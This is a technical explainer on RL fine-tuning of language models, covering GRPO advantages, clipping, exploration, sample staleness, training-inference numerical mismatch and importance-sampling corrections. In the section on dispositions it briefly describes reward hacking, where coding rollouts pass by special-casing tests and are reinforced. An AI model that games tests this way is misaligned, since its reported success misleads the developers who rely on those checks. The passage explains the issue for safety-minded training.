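# Stale samples and missing exploration in RL fine-tuning of language models

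## How reinforcement learning turns sampled answers into changed behaviour

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate worked examples. During RL, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL to improve models at mathematics, programming and tool use, and to shape how they behave. It now takes a large part of developers' computing budget. Lambert (2026) calculates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that RL took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for the DeepSeek R1 model of January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for the Beam model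 of October 2026.

SFT data can be read before training starts, but in RL the model generates its training data as it trains. Two RL runs that start from the same model and use the same reward can therefore learn different things, because they learn from different samples.

RL runs that differ only in random seed can reach similar headline scores. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning development, repeated one RL run with three seeds, which changed the task order and the sampled answers, and got success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. Subtler behaviour can vary much more. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three runs on the same accuracy reward and measured an effect it calls behavioural dependence, relative to perturbed controls. The effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed. The spread between runs exceeded the difference between the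 two reward functions under study. Both studies used only three seeds, but a matching test score looks like weak evidence that two runs taught the model the same behaviour.

This can also happen in a much simpler system where only the sampling varies. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other always 0. All 100 runs had the same rewards and the same starting point. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of them settled on the option with no reward. These percentages mean little for language models, because the experiment used a setting that makes every choice look better than expected. But the feedback loop behind them is more general. Each sample changes the probabilities used to draw the next one, so an unlucky start can reinforce itself.

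### One training step

Given a prompt and the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the weights. Many papers follow older RL work and write $s$ for state and $a$ for action instead. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the two notations as equally valid.

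A training step then goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts.
2. The *sampler*, the copy of the model that generates text, writes several answers to each prompt. One complete answer, or one complete sequence of actions if the model is working as an agent, is a *rollout*.
3. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward. It may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or a program that checks a final answer or runs tests. With a checking program, the method goes by the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).
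4. The trainer turns rewards into *advantages*. An advantage is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline.
5. The *learner*, the copy whose weights are changing, computes a gradient from the rollouts and their advantages and takes a step along it.
6. The sampler receives the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm most of this literature uses, ran this loop with 64 sampled answers per question and one weight update per round of sampling. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

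Learning is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the current policy and *off-policy* when they come from a different one. *Staleness*, or policy lag, is the number of weight updates between the version that generated a rollout and the version that learns from it. It appears whenever several updates share one batch, or when the sampler and learner work in parallel. Even at zero lag, the sampling software and the training software may compute different probabilities for the same token with the same weights, which is called the *training-inference mismatch*.

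### The policy gradient and the GRPO advantage

For $N$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ of a prompt $x$, the basic update direction is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of rollout $y_i$ fastest. The advantage $A_i$ sets the sign and size of the step. A positive advantage pushes the rollout's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing. Since the log-probability of a rollout is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, a single advantage for the whole rollout applies to every token, including the irrelevant ones.

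The choice of baseline separates the main algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robotics and video games, normally trains a second network to predict the expected score. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, drops that network and compares several rollouts of the same prompt with one another:

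$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of $G$ rollouts. The advantages in a group sum to zero.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the success rate $p$. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives them as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced if it is sampled. For example, if one rollout in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven others gets −0.38.

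The size of the whole update has an equally short form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the GRPO step on that prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the wrong rollouts. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is largest for an even split, and zero when all rollouts score the same. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which squares this factor. In a group of eight, one success then carries 44% of the weight of an even split, against 66% under GRPO. So a detail that looks like mere normalisation changes how much a run learns from its hardest prompts.

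### The clipped objective

Generating rollouts is expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, though, the rollouts no longer come from the current policy. PPO and GRPO handle this with an *importance ratio*, the learner's probability for a token divided by the sampler's probability for it:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

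In this expression $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of rollout $i$, $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollout. GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

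$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and their rollouts, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest endpoint. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The last term penalises, with strength $\beta$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before RL. PPO uses the same clipped term with advantages from its second network.

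*Clipping* removes the incentive to move a token's importance ratio beyond the band. When a token has a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, so that token contributes no gradient. The same happens below 0.8 when the advantage is negative. Because of the minimum in the objective, each clip applies on only one side. If a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, with a ratio of 0.7 for example, its gradient still pushes the ratio back up. Clipping does not strictly bound the ratio, because gradients from other tokens can still move it out of the band.

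In Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping has no effect on the first update after fresh rollouts if the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities, because every ratio then equals 1. Under that condition, a run that makes only one update per batch is never affected by clipping. Because the clipping range is proportional, it allows a rare token's probability much less absolute change than a common token's.

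### A worked example

Take one prompt with only three possible answers, and suppose the best of them is rare.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.5 | −0.0104 | −0.00936 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.6 | +0.0896 | +0.00887 |
| C | 0.001 | 1.0 | +0.4896 | +0.00049 |

The policy is a softmax: each answer has an adjustable number, its logit, and its probability is the exponential of that number divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.099 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5104. For such a policy, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient on the logit of answer $i$ as

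$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

with $p_i$ the answer's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. C beats the average by about five and a half times as much as B does, but it is 99 times rarer. The result is that B gets pushed up about 18 times as hard as the best answer.

Those are averages over infinitely many samples. In a real run with groups of 16, C appears in only $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%, of groups. A typical group might hold fourteen copies of A and two of B, and GRPO then gives B an advantage of +2.65 and A −0.38. If C replaces one of the two Bs, C gets +3.80 and the advantage of the remaining B drops to +0.51. This drop comes from a single draw, since the prompt, policy and reward function are the same in both cases.

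Starting probabilities can also slow learning, even without sampling luck. Mei and colleagues also ran the exact gradient, with no sampling, on three options with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it moved to the second-best option and needed more than 7,000 steps to leave it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, calls an effect of the starting model on RL "rich-get-richer dynamics".

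### What happens to answers that no rollout contains

The policy gradient has no term for an answer outside the batch, so an answer that is not sampled is not reinforced, though its probability can still change.

One reason is renormalisation, which can change an unsampled answer's probability regardless of how good the answer is. In the earlier group with fourteen As, two Bs and no C, the advantages sum to zero, so the logit of C does not move. With a step size of 1, A falls from 0.900 to 0.823 and B rises from 0.099 to 0.175. The three probabilities must still add up to one, so C rises from 0.0010 to 0.0013. Later in training, the same effect can lower C's probability. If B has reached 0.899 and A is down to 0.100, a group of fourteen Bs and two As takes C from 0.0010 to 0.00076.

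Shared weights matter more in practice. A language model has no separate logit for each answer, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, including answers to other prompts. In an extreme example from *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained a maths instruction followed by random tokens. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs, although the training prompts contained no maths problems. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

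The same work shows that the outcome also depends on the model being trained, even when the rollouts and rewards are identical. Mao and colleagues took two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs. On rollouts from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. Training on fixed rollouts with random rewards differs greatly from an ordinary run, so these numbers don't measure how much the model being trained usually matters.

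Where the samples come from also affects how much the model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, once with SFT and once with on-policy RL. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but SFT weakened older abilities that RL mostly preserved. The amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. They attribute this to on-policy RL reweighting answers the model already gives, which tends to lead to a solution close to where it started. In a small image-classification version of the problem, they gave SFT labels chosen to minimise this divergence, and it forgot even less than RL. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the distribution the model learns than on the algorithm.

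### Entropy, pass@k, effective support and dispositions

*Exploration* means sampling answers that differ from those the policy gives most often. Several quantities describe how much exploration to expect in a run.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all answers are equally likely. The three-answer policy above has an entropy of 0.33, out of a possible 1.10 (using natural logarithms). C contributes only 0.007 of that, so the best answer could disappear with little visible change in the entropy curve. Entropy also depends on which choices one measures. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found RLVR models whose average entropy per token had risen while the entropy of their final answers had fallen.

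*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability $s$, pass@k equals $1-(1-s)^k$. If only C counts as correct, pass@1 is 0.1%, pass@16 is 1.6% and pass@1000 is 63%. The ranking of two models can reverse as $k$ grows. On a leg-counting task, Wu and colleagues report that a model with long RL training solved 28% of questions in one attempt, against 4% for the model it started from. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 40% and the trained one 30%.

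A softmax gives every finite answer some positive probability, but a run with a finite budget may never sample the rare ones. The *effective support* of a run is the set of answers likely enough to be sampled within its budget. Wu and colleagues use a related threshold for whole questions, and note that with $n$ samples, successes much rarer than $1/n$ seldom appear. If the probabilities stayed where they are, a run that draws 160 rollouts of the example prompt would have a 15% chance of ever sampling C. For most purposes, C is outside the effective support of such a run, though a budget of several thousand rollouts would bring it inside.

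These terms apply to conduct as well as to correct answers. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones not seen in training. The *trait rate* is the share of rollouts that show a given trait, such as exploiting a faulty test. It can be measured on a fixed set of prompts, whereas a disposition has to be inferred because it also covers what the model will do elsewhere. Exploiting the test is a case of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts at a programming task, only two pass, both by special-casing the tests. Those two get the positive advantages. An honest solution would have earned the same reward, but it is not reinforced because no rollout contains it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that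 exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward function evaluates.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

People who discuss RL runs use the word "deterministic" for three different things, and mixing them up leads to wrong diagnoses.

Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, generates an answer by taking the most likely token at each position. Its output doesn't show how spread out the probabilities are. In the example above, choosing the most likely answer returns A every time, and would still do so if A had a probability of 0.40 and the other two answers 0.30 each.

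When a policy is nearly certain, its probabilities have entropy close to zero, and ordinary sampling returns almost the same answer every time. The answers in each group then differ little, so the gradient shrinks and it is hard to train the policy out of this state. The failed runs of Chung and colleagues ended in this state.

Software is reproducible if repeating a computation gives the same numbers. Greedy decoding does not guarantee reproducibility. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) evaluated at temperature 0 but still had to fix the batch size at 128, because vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives different outputs for the same input when the batch size changes. Conversely, reproducible software with a fixed random seed can sample varied rollouts from a high-entropy policy and produce the same rollouts when run again.

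## Measuring how far the samples lag behind the model

Most large RL runs are slightly off-policy because of both staleness and the training-inference mismatch. Both affect the same importance ratio, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

### Where the gap comes from

The simplest source of lag is taking several gradient steps on one round of samples. If the sampler generates enough rollouts for 16 updates, the lag grows from zero at the first update to 15 model versions at the last. The next round of sampling resets it to zero.

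In *asynchronous* training, the sampler and the learner run at the same time, usually on separate GPUs. The learner keeps updating the model while the sampler generates an answer, so the answer is often out of date by the time it is complete. This creates lag even if the learner uses each rollout for only one update.

Long rollouts make the problem worse. Machine Learning at Scale's *Your RL Training Loop Is a Distributed Systems Problem* gives the example of a 30-minute rollout in a system that sends new weights to the sampler every 60 seconds. The system can abort the rollout and lose the work, finish it with the old weights, or switch weights partway through. If it switches, one answer contains text from several policies, and its earliest tokens are the stalest. The sampler also keeps a *KV cache* of intermediate results for the text so far. After a switch, the cache still reflects the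 old weights unless the software recomputes it.

A finished rollout may then wait in a buffer. If the learner takes 144 rollouts per update and the buffer steadily holds 1,152, the average wait is 8 updates. Faster sampling doesn't help here because it only lengthens the queue.

Li and Liu (2025) trace the training-inference mismatch to differences in quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits), numerical precision and *kernels*, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a chip. Kernels matter because computers round as they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, illustrate this with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Adding 0.0078125 to 2.0 gives 2.0 after rounding, no matter how many times you repeat it. But adding two of the small numbers together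 first gives 0.015625, and adding that to 2.0 gives 2.015625. Sampling software extends many answers one token at a time, while training software processes whole answers at once, so the two often add numbers in different orders.

Rounding has larger effects in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks, sending the token through different weights. According to Machine Learning at Scale, this destabilised the training of DeepSeek-V3.2.

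### Why developers accept lag

Synchronous training wastes hardware when answers vary in length. The learner can't start until the longest answer is complete, and most of the others finish well before that. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured how fast one H100 GPU generates text with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Throughput rose almost linearly up to about 128 simultaneous answers, so a GPU finishing a handful of long ones runs far below capacity. Adding more GPUs has diminishing returns because each one gets fewer answers to work on.

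Moving generation to its own GPUs isn't enough to save time; generation and training must also run without waiting for each other. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* describes a library that offers separate GPUs for generation but still makes the trainer wait until every answer has come back. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that an update on six GPUs took 97 seconds with synchronous training and 26 seconds with asynchronous training.

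AReaL, a system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, makes this trade with an adjustable limit on lag. As Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, describe it, samplers write continuously and put finished rollouts into a buffer. The learner updates whenever the buffer holds a full batch, taking the oldest rollouts first and using each one once. When new weights arrive, the samplers pause, recompute their KV caches and continue the unfinished answers. A controller starts a new rollout only if

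$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r-1}{B}\right\rfloor \le i+\eta,$$

where $N_r$ is the number of rollouts generated so far including the new one, $B$ the batch size, $i$ the current weight version and $\eta$ the maximum permitted staleness. With $B = 512$ and $\eta = 4$, the samplers at version 10 may go up to rollout number 7,680, which is enough for 15 batches. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives synchronous training.

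Fu and colleagues also prove that an answer generated by several versions of the model is equivalent to an answer from one combined policy, which uses the appropriate version at each position. The probabilities recorded for each token therefore remain valid for computing importance ratios. AReaL trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, and its final performance on maths and code was as good or better. It used a version of PPO adapted to stale data, so the result doesn't show that the standard objective would have worked as well.

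ServiceNow's PipelineRL sends new weights to the sampler after every update. The sampler pauses briefly to load them, then continues its unfinished rollouts with the old KV cache. The maximum lag, in versions, is roughly the duration of the longest rollout divided by the time between updates. If the longest rollout takes 10 minutes and updates happen every 30 seconds, its first tokens are about 20 versions old when the learner uses them.

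Piché and colleagues trained the Qwen model on maths problems with 128 GPUs, 48 for sampling and 80 for learning. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional run with 32 updates per round of sampling. That was the most updates the conventional method could use, since the run with 64 diverged. The conventional run's speed is partly an estimate, because the researchers simulated it with their own system and corrected for the difference in hardware.

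Some tokens in the PipelineRL run were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49 updates, which is a greater lag than in any conventional run in the comparison. But the data were about as close to on-policy as in a conventional run with 8 updates per round, as judged by effective sample size, which measures how uneven the importance ratios are. Only the early tokens of long answers had such a high lag. A run's maximum lag is therefore a poor measure of how far off-policy its typical token is.

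It is also hard to say how much lag a run can tolerate. In the PipelineRL experiments, conventional runs with 8 and 16 updates per round learned equally well per sample, and learning suffered only at 32. Li and colleagues found slower early learning when they allowed rollouts up to 8 updates old, but they used the larger Qwen3-8B model, much smaller batches and a different loss. Updates can change the policy by different amounts, so a limit that works in one run may be too loose in another. Measuring how much the probabilities have changed is a better guide.

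### What to log

The measurement needs data that the sampler has to save while it writes, because reconstructing them later is expensive or impossible.

1. For every token, store its ID, the weight version that produced it and the log-probability the sampler gave it. Compute this log-probability under the actual sampling settings, since a temperature or top-p setting (top-p excludes unlikely tokens) that the learner ignores creates a further mismatch.
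2. For every rollout, record the learner's version when the rollout is complete and again when the learner uses it.
3. When a batch reaches the learner, compute the log-probabilities of the same token IDs before taking the first gradient step. Converting the text back into tokens is risky, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way.
4. Subtract the sampler's log-probability from the learner's, token by token, and track the results alongside the lag.

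For a token $y_t$ with stored log-probability $\ell_t$, the log-ratio is

$$d_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ell_t,$$

and the importance ratio is $\rho_t = e^{d_t}$. If sampler and learner agree exactly, every $d_t$ is zero. The mean of $|d_t|$ gives the typical size of the disagreement. Positive and negative values can cancel in the plain mean, so it can stay near zero while individual tokens are far off.

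Small differences also add up over an answer. If every token in a 10,000-token answer had a log-ratio of 0.001, the probability of the whole answer would have changed by a factor of about 22,000.

The tail of $|d_t|$ needs separate curves, for example for the 99.9th percentile and the largest value in the batch, because averages hide the rare tokens with extreme ratios. Different measures of divergence weigh these tokens very differently. In the following example, one token's probability rises or falls tenfold, and all other tokens are grouped into one outcome.

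| Sampler's probability | Learner's probability | Total variation | KL divergence | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.0067 | 0.081 |
| 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.0141 | 0.008 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it is the same in both rows. Chi-squared is the average of $(\rho_t-1)^2$ over the sampler's tokens. It is ten times larger in the first row, where the sampler rarely picks the token but the importance ratio is 10 when it does. The KL divergence from sampler to learner is instead larger in the second row. Li and Liu use total variation to measure how much mismatch biases the gradient and chi-squared to measure how much noise it adds, and argue that confusing the two leads to flawed fixes.

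All three can be estimated from the stored log-ratios. The average of $|\rho_t-1|/2$ estimates total variation, and the average of $\rho_t - 1 - d_t$ estimates the KL divergence. The terms in the KL estimate are never negative, so it is less noisy than the average of $-d_t$. The chi-squared estimate is the least reliable because a batch may contain none of the rare tokens that contribute most to the divergence.

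To find the cause of a large log-ratio, it helps to split it in two:

$$d_t = \underbrace{\log \pi^{\text{train}}_{j} - \log \pi^{\text{train}}_{v}}_{\text{lag}} + \underbrace{\log \pi^{\text{train}}_{v} - \log \pi^{\text{sample}}_{v}}_{\text{numerical mismatch}}.$$

$v$ is the model version that generated the token, $j$ is the version that is trained on it, and the superscripts indicate which software computes the probability. Computing the middle terms for old rollouts requires a saved copy of the old weights. A method that doesn't need this copy is to pause the learner, sample a batch with its current weights and score that batch immediately. This batch has zero lag, so any remaining difference comes from the software or from an error in copying the weights.

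*Adding DeepSeek V4 support*, part of the documentation for the RL library verl, warns that such copying errors can be silent, with weights loading without an error message but leaving the experts in the wrong layout. The symptom is a sharp drop in the correlation between the sampler's and the learner's log-probabilities. So it makes sense to do the zero-lag check at the start of a run and after any software change.

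### Lag from writing and lag from waiting

The version records also show where lag builds up. Li and colleagues split the average lag of a rollout with $T$ tokens into two parts:

$$\bar k = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{generation staleness}} + \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{waiting staleness}},$$

where $v_t$ is the version that wrote token $t$, $c$ the learner's version when the rollout is complete, and $j$ the version that learns from it. Suppose version 100 writes the first half of an answer and version 102 the second half. The learner is at version 102 when the answer is complete and uses it at version 107. Generation staleness is then 1 and waiting staleness is 5.

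Separating waiting staleness from generation staleness matters because waiting is often avoidable. Li and colleagues found that waiting staleness was high when backlogs persisted, while generation staleness stayed fairly stable. Their method, PACE (Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness), discards finished rollouts when the buffer is too full. If the buffer holds 800 rollouts and the target is 600, a quarter are surplus, so PACE gradually moves its rejection rate towards 25%. When rollouts are scarce, the rate falls towards zero.

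PACE doesn't simply discard the oldest rollouts. Hard problems tend to produce long answers, which span more weight updates, so a filter based on age alone would remove too many of them. To avoid this, PACE checks how much the policy has changed on the text already written. When new weights interrupt a rollout, the sampler rescores the existing part and takes the mean absolute log-ratio. PACE converts this number into a percentile $q$ among recent rollouts, and then into a weight between 0 and 1:

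$$K_{\text{eff}} = K_{\text{wait}} + \frac{q^\gamma}{q^\gamma + (1-q)^\gamma}\,K_{\text{gen}}.$$

Staleness has two parts, $K_{\text{wait}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$, and PACE rejects the rollouts with the highest effective staleness, $K_{\text{eff}}$. $K_{\text{wait}}$ always counts in full, because rescoring happens before the rollout enters the buffer and misses any later change. $K_{\text{gen}}$ is weighted by drift. With the default $\gamma = 4$, the weight is 0.004 at the 20th percentile of drift and 0.996 at the 80th, so it works almost like a switch. The rollout in the example above would have an effective staleness of about 5 with little drift and about 6 with a lot.

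Li and colleagues tested the method on six sets of competition maths problems, once with plain text answers and once with a model that could run code between reasoning steps. The table gives each method's average accuracy (%) at its best checkpoint within 300 updates.

| Method | Text only | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07 | 45.06 |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.34 | 29.24 |
| PACE, ignoring waiting staleness | 36.15 | 44.18 |
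| PACE, filtering by age alone | 39.20 | 45.82 |
| PACE | 41.29 | 47.91 |

In the text-only test, PACE matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. Filtering added only about two seconds to the 26-second update. The large gain in the test with code is harder to interpret, because PACE sampled on four GPUs and the unfiltered baseline on two.

The version that filtered by age alone earned a higher training reward than synchronous training late in the run but scored lower on the text-only test problems. In a separate check with a fixed policy, prompts with lower accuracy tended to have staler rollouts. Li and colleagues suggest that the age filter shifted training towards easier problems, which would explain both the higher reward and the lower test score. Anyone who drops old rollouts should therefore compare the difficulty and length of what they keep with what they discard.

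### Removing the numerical mismatch

Unlike lag, numerical mismatch can be removed completely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) was an important step toward this. It traced varying outputs to the way servers process requests in batches. When the batch size changes, the server's kernels may add numbers in a different order. A common explanation had been that GPUs run many operations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time. *Batch-invariant* kernels keep the order of addition fixed, so the result for one answer doesn't depend on which others the server is processing.

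This makes the sampler consistent with itself, but the learner must also do the same arithmetic as the sampler. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports an RL run on a small Qwen model in which the vLLM sampler and the training program TorchTitan agreed bit for bit. According to vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), that run used matching kernels imported into both programs but still needed two aligned copies of the model code, while later work shared a single model definition.

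Splitting a large model's matrices over several GPUs can also cause a mismatch, because the sampler often uses a different number of GPUs than the learner and so adds the partial sums in a different order. Zhang, Ding and colleagues fix this with kernels that add in the same tree-shaped order for any number of GPUs. In their training runs, the divergence between sampler and learner fell to zero and rewards were higher than with batch-invariant kernels alone. Entropy also fell faster, so removing the mismatch may leave a run with less exploration.

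In October 2026, vLLM and the training software produced identical log-probabilities for every sampled token of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exact agreement reduced rollout throughput by 8.7%. For mixture-of-experts models, verl can instead record which experts the sampler used and force the learner to use the same ones. This removes the jumps caused by changed routing but leaves the ordinary rounding differences.

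Google followed in November 2026 with a version for its TPU chips, which Zhang and colleagues verified on 64 chips. It fixes the order of addition within and between chips. The sampling software and the learner use the same code to turn the model's outputs into token probabilities. The learner also reuses the sampling software's forward computation, with separate rules for calculating gradients.

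Their method for locating errors also works on other hardware. It compares the log-probabilities computed when the sampler generates the answer token by token, when the sampling software rescores the complete answer, and when the learner scores it. If the first two disagree, the fault is inside the sampling software, but if they agree and only the learner differs, it lies between the sampling software and the learner.

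The two programs can agree bit for bit only when they use the same weights and the same preceding computation. A sampler that switches to new weights but keeps its old KV cache computes probabilities that no single version of the model would reproduce exactly. Piché and colleagues found that keeping the old cache added only slightly to the divergence.

Aligned kernels do not reduce the lag between weight versions. REINFORCE Zero, the asynchronous method that Shen and colleagues describe, uses aligned kernels but still trains on agent rollouts 64 updates old, and it uses importance weighting to correct for their age. Shen and colleagues report that the gap from lag changes smoothly, whereas the gap from mismatched kernels fluctuates and persists despite importance weighting.

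## Correcting the update for stale samples

A trainer can keep stale rollouts and correct the update, rather than discard them as PACE does or leave hardware idle while waiting for fresh ones. Most corrections build on *importance sampling*, which weights each rollout by its probability under the learner divided by its probability under the sampler.

### How importance sampling works

Write $\mu(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the sampler gave answer $y$. The learner needs the average of $A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over its own answers, but it only has the sampler's. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ turns one average into the other:

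$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}}_{w(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the sampler's answers, each with weight $w(y)$. With enough samples it gives exactly the current policy's gradient.

Suppose the three-answer policy from the earlier example (A 0.900, B 0.099, C 0.001) generated the rollouts, and the learner has since moved to 0.800, 0.198 and 0.002. A has a weight of 0.889, while B and C each have a weight of 2. The unweighted average reward of the rollouts is 0.5104. The weighted average is 0.5208, which is the average reward of the learner's current policy.

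The identity holds only if the sampler can produce every answer that the learner can. If a top-p setting removes C from the sampler, the weighted average is 0.5188. Other weights for A and B could at best match the correct average by coincidence, because C is never sampled. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) switched top-p off in their experiments for *Stale but Stable* to meet this condition.

In practice, the same is true of answers outside the run's effective support. If the sampler gives an answer a probability of one in a billion and the learner gives it one in a thousand, its weight is a million, but that weight has no effect unless a batch contains the answer.

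### Effective sample size

The practical difficulty is that the weights can be very uneven. If one rollout in a batch of eight has a weight of 10 and the other seven have a weight of 1, a single rollout supplies most of the update. *Effective sample size* (ESS) converts this into an equivalent number of equally weighted rollouts:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The ESS here is 17² / 107, or 2.7. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable Asynchrony* that the variance of the weighted gradient is roughly the variance of one rollout's gradient divided by the ESS, provided the weights and gradients are weakly correlated. This batch of eight rollouts is therefore about as noisy as an ordinary batch of three.

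Length makes the problem much worse, because the weight of an answer is the product of its token ratios. Suppose the log-ratios of the tokens are independent, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.02. Their sum over $T$ tokens has a variance of $T\sigma^2$ and is close to normal, so the weights are close to log-normal. For log-normal weights in a large batch,

$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{N} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-T\sigma^2}.$$

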